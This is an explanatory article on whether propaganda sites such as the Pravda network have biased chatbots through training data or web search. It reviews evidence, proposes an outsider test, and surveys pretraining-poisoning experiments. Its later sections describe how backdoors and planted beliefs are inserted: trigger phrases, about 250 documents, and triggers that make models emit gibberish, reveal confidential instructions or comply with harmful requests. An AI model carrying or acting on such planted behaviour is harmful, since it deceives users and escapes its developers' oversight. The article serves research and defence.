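# Have attacks on training data given deployed language models a political bias?

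## How propaganda could reach a chatbot

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs that have learned from an enormous body of text to predict which words come next. Most of that text comes from the open web, where anyone can publish, and many chatbots also search the web while they answer. Outsiders can therefore try to influence a chatbot's answers by publishing web pages. States have long aimed propaganda at people, but since early 2025 several research groups have argued that the Pravda network, a pro-Kremlin group of websites, publishes mainly for machines. If a campaign of this kind worked, it could tilt answers on political matters for users who had never visited a propaganda site. It is hard to judge whether one has worked without knowing whether its text reached the answers through the model's training data or through a web search.

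### Through the weights

Suppose that a website publishes a false story: the mayor of Karsova, an invented town, has sold the town's ambulances to a foreign army.

First, a crawler, a program that goes from page to page and saves copies, has to visit the Karsova site. Many AI developers draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Its monthly releases each hold roughly 2 billion items, according to *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. The site's owner can make the crawler's work easier with a robots.txt file, which lists the parts of a site that crawlers may visit, and a sitemap, which lists its pages. The owner can also accidentally keep the ambulance story out of the archive by loading it through a script, because Common Crawl's bot saves raw HTML and does not run JavaScript.

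Next the developer filters the collection. Meta, for example, removes duplicates and scores pages for quality before training. If forty sister sites carry the same story word for word, deduplication may leave only one copy, and a quality filter may remove that one too. The remaining pages go into pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The model predicts the text piece by piece, and the training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, to improve its predictions. One story among billions of pages will usually change the weights very little.

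Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. In post-training, the developer trains it further on example answers and feedback, which may strengthen, weaken or hide whatever the model learned about the mayor. The developer then releases the model with its weights fixed. Someone who asks about Karsova a year later could get the false story with no link, date or other sign of its source.

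### Through web search

The search route can take hours instead of months. When a user asks whether the mayor sold the ambulances, the chatbot sends a query to a search engine and gives the model the text of a handful of pages along with the question. The model writes its answer from that text, often with links. If no newspaper has written about Karsova's ambulances, the search may find only the false story. The model's weights do not change, so a user who asks the same question with search switched off gets an answer that is not influenced by the page containing the story, unless that page was already used in training.

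The routes differ most in how easily propaganda can be removed. When a chatbot relies on search, its operator can put a website on a blocklist, and the next answer comes without it. Andreyeva describes a similar correction in *Taming the Machines*, an article on Russian propaganda and chatbots. She asked the chatbot Perplexity about an invented story from November 2025, which claimed that investigators had found jewels stolen from the Louvre at the home of a friend of Ukraine's president. Perplexity confirmed the story, but a week later it answered that no reliable source supported it. Her test does not show whether a block, a new ranking, newer pages or something else changed the answer, but a search-based answer can evidently change within a week.

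Blocking has limits, since an operator can always register new addresses, but the Pravda network has been easier to block than its size suggests. Of the 182 addresses researchers had listed by early 2025, 137 were subdomains of a single domain, so one blocklist entry would block three quarters of them.

Removing a falsehood is harder after training. Taking the Karsova page off the web does not change a model that has already learned from it, and deleting the page from the archive helps only later models. A developer can change an answer without retraining the model in full, although DFRLab calls full retraining, which is very expensive, "the only fix". DFRLab ran its own tests on a base model because the later training of conversational models obscures their raw behaviour, which implies that post-training can suppress what a model learned in pretraining. But a developer has to know about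 the falsehood before correcting it, and the suppressed material may reappear when a question is worded differently.

### The Pravda network

An investigation unrelated to AI exposed the network. *Portal Kombat* (2024), a report by VIGINUM, the French government's service against foreign digital interference, described 193 websites that its analysts had examined between September and December 2023. Of these, 147 were local news portals for Russian and Ukrainian towns, the oldest dating from 2013. Another 41, registered in 2022 after Russia's full-scale invasion, addressed Russian speakers in Ukraine. The other five went live in June 2023 for audiences in western Europe and the United States, and their addresses began with "pravda", Russian for "truth".

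The sites published only posts that software had copied from Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and official websites. For the western editions, the software machine-translated the posts so badly that one French article called France's foreign minister, Catherine Colonna, "The Column". The five "pravda" sites published 152,464 articles in under three months.

VIGINUM treated people as the targets, and its analysis does not cover chatbots or training data. It said the western sites existed to present the invasion favourably, denigrate Ukraine and its leaders, and sharpen divisions in countries that supported Kyiv. It also noticed efforts to improve search rankings. The French site ranked poorly for broad queries such as "Russia War" but came first on Google for narrow, topical ones.

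Within weeks of the operation's exposure, *Russian disinformation network Pravda grew bigger in the EU* (2024), from EDMO, a European group of fact-checkers and researchers, reported that it had expanded markedly. VIGINUM traced the sites to TigerWeb, an IT company in Crimea, and the European Union sanctioned the company and its founder, Yevgeny Shevchenko, in 2025, according to DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026).

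The idea that the sites were meant for machines came from *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops*, published on 26 February 2025 by the American Sunlight Project, a Washington research group. The group had counted 97 distinct sites by then, including editions for NATO, for Emmanuel Macron and for speakers of Basque. It proposed that the network "may have been custom-built" to flood language models with pro-Russian text, a technique it named "LLM grooming". It compared grooming to search engine optimisation, the practice of getting websites to rank well in search results, but said grooming differs in its malign intent, which is to make a model more likely to reproduce a chosen narrative.

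The group worried mostly about training datasets. Eight days later, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) described another route, the infiltration of data that chatbots retrieve. It reported that ten chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33 percent of the time. Sadeghi and Blachez work for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. NewsGuard launched a service to protect language models from foreign influence alongside the audit, so it had a commercial interest in the subject. From then on, "grooming" could mean planting text in a model's training data or in search results, and this ambiguity has muddled much of the later argument.

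### How much it publishes, and who reads it

Published figures for the network's output are less certain than they look. The best known, 3.6 million articles a year, comes from the American Sunlight Project. Its researchers picked ten of the 97 sites at random, counted what each published over 48 hours in January or February 2025, found a mean of 213.4 articles, and scaled that up to the whole network and a full year. The Serbian-language site alone published 1,112 of the 2,134 articles in the sample, so a different ten sites could have given a very different total. The researchers thought the estimate was low because their sample had missed the busiest sites. Sadeghi and Blachez then gave the number as "3,600,000 articles in 2024". This appears to be the same projection presented as a count for 2024, although the sample was taken in 2025.

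*Claude’s Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) cites NewsGuard's figure of 6.3 million articles for 2025. But *Link by link* (2025), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), put the network's total output since 2014 at a little over 6 million. ISD looked at about 90 sites and NewsGuard at 280, which may explain some of the gap. The pace also varies. The Czech news site Centrum.cz reports an analysis by the German broadcaster NDR, which found more than 800,000 articles on the German edition in three years, or about 730 a day, but only about 100 a day in June 2026. These sources support an estimate of millions of articles for 2025, but not a more precise figure.

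The network's sites draw few readers for the amount they publish. The American edition had 955 visits in December 2024, averaging 29 seconds each, and the following month it published 3,474 articles in two days. Half of the network's Telegram channels had eight subscribers or fewer. These figures come from the newer outlets, and the older sites drew more visits. In November 2023 VIGINUM found an average of about 31,000 visits to each of the five original "pravda" sites, and 55,000 to the Spanish one.

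### Who the sites are for

The American Sunlight Project concluded from the sites' defects that their intended audience was probably automated. The sites had no search function, pictures overlapped, and scrolling often failed. The Basque edition carried nothing about Basque communities. The group reasoned that an operator who wanted human readers would fix such problems, as the Russian state broadcaster RT does on its own polished site. Katharina Bews, the data journalist behind the NDR analysis, came to the same view after working through hundreds of thousands of German articles.

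This shows that the operator cares little about human visitors, but several different motives would fit the same facts.

Search ranking is the obvious explanation for the network's design. DFRLab explains the network's presence in Common Crawl partly by its robots.txt file and sitemap, but any site that wants to appear on Google provides these. Shevchenko spent his early career in web development and search optimisation, according to a biography that Centrum.cz takes from EK Stratcom Centre, a group of exiled Russian professionals. A network designed for Google in 2023 would have begun to reach chatbots, without any redesign, once they started searching the web. The design is less suited to getting propaganda into training data, because deduplication is meant to remove verbatim copies. The American Sunlight Project conceded in a footnote that nobody outside the companies knows whether dataset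 builders would filter out such duplicates.

Another motive is evading sanctions. The EU banned RT and Sputnik, another state outlet, after the 2022 invasion. DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025) described the reposting and translating as an effort to reach a wider audience and get round such measures. This fits the editions in European languages but poorly explains one aimed at North Korea.

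*LLMs grooming or data voids*, a 2025 article by researchers in Manchester and Bern, warns that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence, partly to "justify propaganda budgets". A contractor paid by output would produce this pattern of enormous volume and almost no readers, so low traffic doesn't show whether the sites are meant for machines or for whoever funds them. It is also unclear who that is. NewsGuard's *The Who and How of Ten Years of Russian Disinformation* calls the sites "pro-Kremlin", a label it reserves for operations whose funding is unknown or unclear, although a 2025 NewsGuard headline had called the network well-funded.

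The timing gives the AI theory little support either. The American Sunlight Project noted that the Pravda sites appeared in early 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. But VIGINUM had found nearly the same template, and the same automated copying, on 41 sites registered between April and December 2022, a period that was nearly over when ChatGPT came out. Chatbots can therefore explain, at most, why the network later grew.

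In January 2025 John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who fled to Russia, told a conference of Russian officials in Moscow that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". Alena Radina, writing for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), cites an Australian news report in which he claimed that his websites had already infected about 35 per cent of the world's AI. This is good evidence that the idea was being promoted to officials in Moscow. It is weaker evidence about Pravda, since NewsGuard ties Dougan to a different operation, CopyCop, although the wider network that VIGINUM describes has amplified CopyCop material, and EK Stratcom Centre believes that Dougan has some part in Pravda's influence on AI. But Dougan had his own reasons to tell officials that his work was effective.

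Confidence that the network was built for language models has grown faster than the evidence. In February 2025 the claim was that it "may" have been; by March NewsGuard had "confirmed" it, and by 2026 DFRLab thought it "almost certainly" true. Neither the American Sunlight Project's report nor DFRLab's audit cites a contract, an instruction or a statement from TigerWeb. Investigators directly observed the copying, the automation and the small readership, and inferred from them that AI systems are the target. That inference is reasonable for the expansion of 2024 and 2025, when the network added many editions for audiences that hardly existed, but poor for the network's beginnings. Most likely TigerWeb built a cheap system for copying articles to reach search engines and get past the bans, and chatbots became a second use for it, perhaps by now the main one.

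## What would count as a successful attack

Researchers who disagree about LLM grooming often disagree about what would prove it. DFRLab found Pravda articles in Common Crawl and got a Meta model to recite a Russian state article, and it concluded that training data is already compromised. The researchers behind *LLMs grooming or data voids* found that chatbots seldom supported Kremlin claims, and saw little evidence of grooming. Both sets of findings can be right, because a text can enter a model without changing what the model tells people about politics. An attack on training data has given a deployed model a political bias only if all of these conditions hold:

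1. An outside party published the text in order to influence a model.
2. The text entered the model's training data.
3. The effect appears when the model answers without web search.
4. The effect survives post-training, so that users of the released model encounter it.
5. The effect extends to questions that the planted text did not cover.
6. The effect is larger than the ordinary variation between wordings, languages and model versions.
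7. The effect would be absent if nobody had planted the text.

Web search is the easiest of these to control for, because researchers can switch it off in many models. In its classification of attacks on AI, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, separates "training data control", the ability to insert or modify training examples, from "resource control", the ability to modify documents or web pages that a model reads while it answers. Some prominent figures concern only resource control. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, reports that state-aligned outlets appeared in 57 percent of answers from chatbots that could search the web. Every prompt also told the chatbots to cite sources, so the figure doesn't show what the models learned in training.

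The effect of a successful attack should survive post-training, because most people only use the finished product. If a base model shows a slant and the chatbot built on it does not, the slant is a concern for developers who use the base model but does not affect the chatbot's users. The effect should also last. Radina argues in a UTS article that groomed behaviours are "not necessarily stable", since developers keep updating models and improving their safeguards. If a model repeats a falsehood in one version but not the next, the falsehood may have done harm, but it was hardly a lasting bias.

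A slant must also appear in answers that the attacker did not plant. Suppose a model has learned from planted text that the mayor of Karsova sold the town's ambulances. If it now also describes her budget, her police and her election less favourably, it has learned a negative attitude towards her as well as the story. Experimenters test for this by leaving some questions out of the planted text. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) tested post-trained models on held-out prompts and found that they still favoured the side the planted text had promoted. However, those prompts concerned the same pairs of things that the text had compared, so they tested whether the slant carried over to new wordings, not to new subjects.

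Chatbots' answers also vary for reasons unrelated to propaganda. In *LLMs grooming or data voids*, repeating a prompt changed whether the chatbot supported a false claim 3 to 4 percent of the time for three of the four chatbots, and 17 percent of the time for Google's Gemini. Kamińska and Klynina (2026), in *Friend or Foe?*, studied Russian disinformation in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They concluded that the make-up of the training text, its coverage of a language and the format of the prompt mattered more than a model's cultural origin. A difference in answers between two models or two languages is therefore weak evidence of planted text until a researcher has ruled out these other causes.

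The last condition, that the bias would be absent without the planted text, is the hardest to check. In a laboratory, researchers can train one copy of a model on poisoned text and another on clean text. *Layer of Truth* (2025) includes such a control, and further training on clean text changed the model's score on a standard test only slightly. Outsiders cannot run this comparison on ChatGPT or Claude. In *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature*, Waight, Yang and colleagues link state media to the way chatbots describe governments, but they concede that their experiments cannot fully replace a comparison with a commercial model trained without such media.

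The Pravda network makes this condition even harder to meet. Since its articles are copies, a model that repeats one of its claims may have learned it from the original. The network's poor translations might help distinguish the copy from the original. The American Sunlight Project noticed that Pravda sites often spell BRICS, the group of emerging economies, as "BRIKS", after the Russian. A model that completed an article with that spelling probably did not learn it from a professionally edited English page, although other crude translations from Russian could contain the same mistake.

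### From a page in a dataset to a change of opinion

Most published findings meet only some of these conditions. They can be ranked roughly into levels, and the Karsova ambulance story could in principle reach every level.

At the lowest level, a researcher finds the story in a training dataset or in the archive the dataset was built from. This shows that a crawler reached the page, but not that a particular developer kept it or that a model learned anything from it. Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from a news site belonging to Doppelgänger, a Russian influence operation, yet DFRLab could not get Meta's model to reproduce the site's content.

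If a model completes the ambulance story word for word from its first sentence, its training data almost certainly included the story, provided the text is long and distinctive. But reciting a text doesn't show that the model endorses it. DFRLab also got the Meta model to recall the phone numbers of public relations firms, and a model can recite a dictator's speech and still criticise the dictator. The test can also miss influence, since a model might pick up a political bias from thousands of similar articles without memorising any of them.

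A stronger result is that the model, with search off, tells an ordinary user that the mayor sold the ambulances, since a planted falsehood may then be reaching people. Before attributing the answer to the planted page, a researcher has to rule out other explanations, because language models sometimes invent facts or go along with a false premise in the question. The attribution is more convincing if the model volunteers details that only the planted page contained, such as the price. Even then, the model has only been shown to be wrong about one event, and its other answers about Karsova's politics may be even-handed.

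Slant on one issue is the weakest result that counts as a political bias. At this level, the model leans against the mayor across many questions, including ones where it has no false claim to repeat. This slant is contentious to measure because people disagree about what a neutral answer would be. FDD counted citations partly because it saw "no universal standard" for evaluating bias. Researchers can avoid some of this difficulty by comparing a model with its own earlier version, because they can then measure which way its answers shifted without deciding what neutral is.

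A general ideological shift would change the model's answers on subjects that have little to do with Karsova. The model might side with the foreign government on sanctions, press freedom and other countries' elections. Experiments that implant one belief do not demonstrate such a shift, and neither do backdoors, which affect only prompts that contain a trigger. To cause one, an attacker would need to plant text on many subjects, as the Pravda network does, or find a belief that changes the model's other beliefs when implanted.

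On the last step of the ladder, people in Karsova change their minds about the mayor after talking to a chatbot. Only a study of people can show this, because users may ignore a badly slanted chatbot, and a single falsehood from a model with no slant could change a vote if it came at the right moment. Waight and colleagues cite other researchers' experiments in which AI persuaded people, but their own studies measured what models wrote, not what readers then believed.

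Security specialists would count a much smaller effect as a success. NIST recognises "targeted poisoning", which changes a model's output on only a small number of chosen inputs, so the ambulance lie alone would qualify if someone had planted it for that purpose. An attack can therefore succeed in the security sense without giving a model a political bias.

### Whether an attack has to be deliberate

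A model could meet every condition except the first if it picked up a clear political slant from text that nobody intended to influence it. Whether that counts as an attack depends on the definition.

NIST limits data poisoning to cases where an adversary controls part of the training data. It defines an "integrity violation" as deliberate interference that makes a system produce outputs serving the attacker's objective, and it excludes flaws that cause failures without an adversary. The American Sunlight Project similarly defines grooming by malign intent. Under this security definition, an article that RT wrote for human readers is not an attack, even if a model learns from it and repeats its claims.

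Waight and colleagues start from the effect instead. They call the influence of state media on models "conceptually similar to training data poisoning" but add that it "does not necessarily require intent", and they believe that the influence has so far been "indirect and unintentional". There is a good case for this approach, because a slanted answer misleads a user whatever the publisher's motive, and outsiders can measure answers but usually have to guess at motives. A definition based on effects also covers censorship, since a government that forces critical articles offline biases what crawlers find without planting any text.

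Developers who clean datasets also have practical reasons to care about effects. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a multilingual model, reports filtering out domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network. The developers also filtered other Russian-language text by topic, because on some topics it was likely to reflect a single state-endorsed view that came from "legal suppression of the alternatives". For their purposes, it made little difference whether a page's author had language models in mind.

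The effects definition has no obvious limit. Waight and colleagues note that companies, interest groups and religious denominations can shape training data by the same means as states. If everyone who publishes a great deal of text from one point of view is an attacker, the word means little more than "source". FDD's list of state-aligned media already puts Al Jazeera, an international broadcaster, in the same category as Pravda. Intent also affects what happens after a developer responds, because an adversary whose pages fail a quality filter has more reason to rewrite them until they pass than a state newspaper with its own readers.

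The Pravda network is hard to classify under either definition. The American Sunlight Project proposed three motives for it, which could all operate at once: grooming models, saturating the web with pro-Russian text, and making people meet the same claim in several places, since people more readily believe what they have heard before. Only grooming is aimed at machines. The group also judged the risk of such text reaching models to be very high "regardless of intent", so its warning did not depend on the motive it had used to define grooming. Some of the text may also reach models through people who have no wish to help Russia. Wikipedia articles have cited Pravda pages as sources, and a model could learn a claim from one of those articles without training on a Pravda page.

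Intent also complicates the argument over data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little. *LLMs grooming or data voids* treated the two explanations in its title as rivals. The paper argued that successful grooming would produce references to Pravda across all kinds of questions, whereas data voids would confine them mostly to obscure ones, and it found them mostly on obscure ones. But Maristany de las Casas (2025), in the ISD investigation *Talking points*, describes grooming as an attempt to target data voids, in which case a successful campaign would produce the same pattern. *LLMs grooming or data voids* acknowledged this possibility but doubted that it applied to Pravda, which copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. Whatever the motive, references that appear only on obscure questions are poor evidence of a broad slant.

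It is better to judge intent separately, because evidence on the other six conditions can establish that outside text has biased a model. Investigators can then examine whether the publisher meant to influence a model.

### A test that outsiders could run

Outsiders cannot retrain a commercial model without the propaganda, so the best feasible test compares two models from the same developer, one with a knowledge cutoff before the surge of propaganda and one with a cutoff after it. The researcher turns search off and asks both models the same questions.

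A before-and-after comparison depends on when crawlers collected the pages, which can be long after the sites published them. According to DFRLab, Common Crawl held only 37 Pravda articles in November 2024 but about 40,000 in English a year later. A model with a cutoff in mid-2024 would therefore be a reasonable "before" model for English, even though the network had been publishing since 2023. Developers that run their own crawlers may have collected the articles earlier.

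Some of the questions should concern false claims that the network pushed heavily. The others should be controls, meaning false claims of similar age and obscurity that the network left alone. Suppose that the researcher gets the following results, which are invented:

| Answers that repeat a false claim (invented figures) | Older model | Newer model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted topics | 12% | 20% | +8 points |
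| Control topics | 12% | 18% | +6 points |

The newer model also repeats more falsehoods on topics that the network ignored, perhaps because its developer made it refuse fewer questions and it now guesses more often. If that change added 6 points on every topic, the planted text could account for only 2 points of the 8-point rise. Without the controls, journalists could attribute the whole rise to propaganda.

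This calculation, which statisticians call difference-in-differences, assumes that the rates for the two sets of topics would have changed by the same amount without the flood. That assumption could fail if politicians began to repeat the targeted claims, which would raise the rate even if Pravda had no effect, or if the developer added safeguards on the war in Ukraine, which would hide a real effect. Researchers can check the assumption by testing several versions of the model from before the flood. If the two rates were already diverging, a gap of 2 points is weak evidence that the flood had an effect. Researchers can also check whether the rise is largest for the claims and languages in which the network published most.

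To find a slant as well as false claims, the researcher would add open questions that the planted articles do not answer, on the same political issues. People who do not know which version of the model wrote each answer could then judge which side it favours.

### How many answers the test needs

Small differences are easy to miss. In *LLMs grooming or data voids*, 5 percent of answers supported a false claim. Suppose that the true rate is 5 percent for an older model and 8 percent for a newer one. Researchers commonly aim for 80 percent power, which means that the test would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. They also commonly use a 5 percent significance level, which means that it would raise a false alarm one time in twenty if the models did not differ. The number of independent answers that they need from each model is then approximately:

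n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.92) ÷ (0.08 − 0.05)² ≈ 1,055

The figure 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. The middle bracket reflects how much the two rates vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of answers needed.

The invented results in the table would be far harder to confirm, because the researcher has to compare two changes, each with its own random error. Detecting the remaining 2 points with the same power would take about 10,200 independent answers for each of the four percentages, or more than 40,000 in total. Asking both models the same questions can reduce this number by removing some of the variation between questions.

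Researchers cannot reach these totals by repeating a few questions. *LLMs grooming or data voids* collected its 416 answers by putting just 13 prompts to four chatbots in two cities, four times each. The repeats were a sensible way to measure randomness, but they add much less information about how often chatbots repeat falsehoods in general. If a chatbot rejects a story about biological laboratories once, it will probably reject it the next three times too. Researchers would get very different answers with another 13 stories, and they cannot find that out by repeating the same prompts.

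If each of k prompts gets m answers, and the correlation between answers to the same prompt is r, a standard formula makes the whole set equivalent to km ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r) independent answers. With an invented correlation of 0.5, asking 13 prompts 81 times each gives 1,053 answers, equivalent to only about 26 independent ones. Telling 5 percent from 8 percent takes slightly more than 1,053 independent answers. Asking each prompt more times would barely help, because the equivalent number can never exceed k ÷ r, which is 26 here. The researcher needs many more false claims, each from a different story, since ten rewordings of the ambulance question still test only one claim.

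## Experiments that plant text in a model's training data

Researchers who train their own models can compare a poisoned copy with a clean one, which outsiders cannot do with a commercial chatbot. But training takes so much computing power that they mostly work with small models. In *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), each model of 6.9 billion parameters, or weights, took about 20,000 hours of high-end chip time.

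These experiments have also mostly planted backdoors, as Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) point out in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*. A backdoor works only when the prompt contains a trigger, usually an odd string of characters. Belief manipulation biases the model's answers to anyone who asks about the subject, with no trigger needed, so it is much closer to what a propagandist would want.

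### The first test on post-trained models

In 2024, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* reported the first experiment to poison pretraining data and then test the effect on finished chatbots. The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process). Planted text made up 0.1 percent of those tokens, or 100 million. They then post-trained the models with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, followed by direct preference optimisation, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

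The team planted four behaviours separately. Three were backdoors that would make the model write gibberish, repeat its confidential instructions, or comply with a harmful request when the trigger appeared. The fourth, belief manipulation, covered 50 comparisons of products, such as HP and Epson printers, and 50 of facts, such as whether the Yangtze is longer than the Nile. For each comparison, the team planted conversations in which an assistant always favoured the same side, and in the factual comparisons that side was always wrong.

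The backdoor that produced gibberish survived post-training almost intact. The backdoor that revealed instructions and the manipulation of beliefs about both products and facts also survived, but the backdoor for harmful requests did not measurably survive.

This is the best evidence that planted opinions can reach the users of a finished model, but it has limits. The team tried smaller amounts of planted text only in the attack that made the model produce gibberish. That attack still worked at 0.001 percent, but the figure does not apply to beliefs. The opinions were also easy to plant. Post-training examples seldom compare HP with Epson, so little in the later training would have contradicted the planted preference. A claim about a war or an election is more likely to meet examples that teach the model to be accurate or even-handed.

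### Why 250 documents would not be enough for a slant

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the 250-document figure that people often quote about propaganda. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each model's training data, each pairing a trigger phrase with random tokens. With 250 documents, models of every size wrote gibberish after the trigger and ordinary text without it. The attack failed with 100 documents.

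Larger models needed no more planted documents than smaller ones, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker must control a certain share of the data, which becomes harder as datasets grow. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 planted documents made up 0.00016 percent of the tokens.

This matters for security, but it is weak evidence about political slant. A trigger phrase appears only in the planted documents, so everything the model learns about it comes from the attacker, however much other text the developer adds. But if a developer doubles the dataset, it will also contain roughly twice as many pages about a political subject such as NATO, most of which the attacker did not write. Very obscure subjects may be an exception. Two hundred and fifty planted pages about the mayor of Karsova could easily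 be most of what the web holds about her, so a claim about her might behave much like a trigger.

Experiments on false facts suggest, but don't prove, that planted text has less effect when other training text contradicts it. *Layer of Truth* gave Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters further pretraining on text about 52 well-established facts, and varied how much of the text stated a false version. The models preferred the false answer in 5 to 9 percent of cases when 10 percent of the text was false, in 27 to 33 percent when 50 percent was false, and in more than 55 percent when 90 percent or more was false. For example, a model that had known that hockey players hit a puck answered after this training that they hit a ball.

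Every run was equally long, however, so a run with more false statements also had fewer true ones. The results therefore cannot separate the effect of a larger share of false statements from that of a larger number. A cleaner test would keep the number of false documents constant and add true ones. Concrete, widely known facts shifted more than specialised ones. That may be because the further training contained almost nothing except the 52 facts, whereas a developer's real data would keep repeating the true version of a widely known fact, such as one about hockey.

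Another experiment shows that the number 250 fits beliefs poorly. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 40 false facts, with different numbers of documents for each. The model believed the facts 8 percent of the time with one document per fact, 28 percent with 100 and 32 percent with 500. There was no threshold beyond which the model accepted the facts, and the last 400 documents added only 4 points. These were also bare factual claims, and believing them falls well short of having a political slant.

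The 250-document result also concerns base models only. Souly and colleagues say they did not assess whether their backdoors would persist through realistic post-training, and explored only "a narrow subset of backdoors". Later papers have overstated the result. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), for example, cites the experiment as showing that planted behaviour survives both stages of post-training.

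### A preference that mostly disappeared

The most informative experiment on opinions is in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026). The team estimated how much planted text would get through a developer's filters. They also measured how training on that text affected a model, both before and after post-training.

The researchers pretrained models of 65 million, 150 million, 260 million, 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters on filtered web text, using about 40 tokens per parameter. In each run they tried to make the model prefer one company to a rival. The pairs were Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 short passages that favoured one company on grounds such as safety or cost. They planted 40 of the passages and kept 20 for testing. The planted text made up 0.1, 0.01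 or 0.001 percent of the tokens. Afterwards they fine-tuned the models on examples of chat and safe behaviour that contained no planted text.

The team scored each model by comparing the probability it gave a passage favouring the promoted company with the probability it gave the same passage with the names swapped. A model with no preference would score about 50 percent, and one that always favoured the promoted company would score 100 percent.

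The clean base model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 52.5 percent. With planted text at 0.1 percent of tokens it scored 71.5 percent, a shift of 19.0 points. After post-training the gap between the poisoned and the clean model was only 2.6 points. The share of the effect that survived was therefore:

2.6 ÷ 19.0 ≈ 0.14, or 14 percent

The same division for the other sizes, again with planted text at 0.1 percent of tokens, gives this:

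| Parameters | Shift in base model | Shift after post-training | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 points | +7.4 points | 40% |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 | 14% |

The base models were about equally easy to influence at every size, but post-training removed more of the influence from the larger ones. The trend is uneven, since the 709-million model kept less than the 1.3-billion one, and the last two rows are too imprecise to rank. The test used 20 passages for each of three pairs of companies, so 2.6 points is one or two passages out of 60. After post-training, the amount of planted text made no clear difference either. The largest model's remaining shift was 2.3, 3.3 and 2.6 points when planted text made up 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 percent of tokens. Since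 a hundred times as much planted text left about the same small shift, some of that shift is probably noise.

The format of the planted text also mattered. The figures above come from passages laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily catch. Passages with no labels, only a question followed by an answer in plain prose, moved the largest base model almost as far, by 18.2 points, but after post-training the shift was −0.3 points, effectively zero. Of the formats tested, this one looks most like ordinary web text, though it still differs from a propaganda article.

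The number of planted tokens predicted the effect on a base model much better than their percentage did, which supports Souly and colleagues, for opinions as well as for gibberish. Larger models trained on more text, so the same percentage meant more planted tokens. The 65-million-parameter model at 0.01 percent and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001 percent both saw a little under 300,000 planted tokens, and their base versions shifted by similar amounts, 9.5 and 11.1 points. At ten times those doses, the shifts were 18.6 and 17.6 points. But the models started with almost no preference between the companies, so the planted text had little to overcome. The effect also levelled off at around 20 points. For the largest model, raising the dose from 0.01 to 0.1 percent added only 0.3 points.

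The trend in the table comes from five small models and one post-training recipe, which is too little evidence to conclude that post-training would remove every opinion planted in models hundreds of times larger. The results do show that a large effect on a base model is a poor guide to what users of the finished chatbot will see.

### Why the studies disagree about persistence

The 2024 experiments found that planted preferences persist, while those of Graf and colleagues found that they mostly don't. Part of this apparent disagreement is over what "persist" means. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* counts an attack as persistent if it has any measurable effect after post-training, compared with a clean model. By that standard, even a shift of 2.6 points might qualify, given enough test questions. The 2024 team also had no scores for belief manipulation before post-training, because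 their planted conversations were hard to test on a base model. Their results therefore don't show how much of the effect post-training removed.

The amount of planted text does not obviously explain the difference. The earlier team spread their 100 million tokens over many comparisons, with at most about 2 million for each. Graf and colleagues used all their planted text on one pair of companies, which came to about 52 million tokens for their largest model at 0.1 percent of the training data. Most of the effect still disappeared, even though they planted far more text per comparison.

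Post-training is a more likely reason. The 2024 experiments used two older collections of conversations, while Graf and colleagues used parts of Dolci, a newer collection made for the Olmo 3 model. The 2024 experiments also included an additional stage, preference optimisation, so the number of stages cannot be the reason. The content and amount of the examples might be the reason, but to find out, someone would have to put the same poisoned model through both post-training procedures, which neither team did.

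The effect of planted text also depends on when in training a model encounters it. In a smaller experiment, Souly and colleagues taught a model of 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued its pretraining on clean text. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed the planted text into the data. Tice and colleagues found that text added only in the last tenth of a base model's training had most of the effect of text added throughout. The effect of late text has less time to fade, which may help explain why backdoors survived safety training in an earlier study by Hubinger and colleagues, who inserted them by fine-tuning after pretraining. Someone who publishes propaganda on the web cannot control when a model will train on it.

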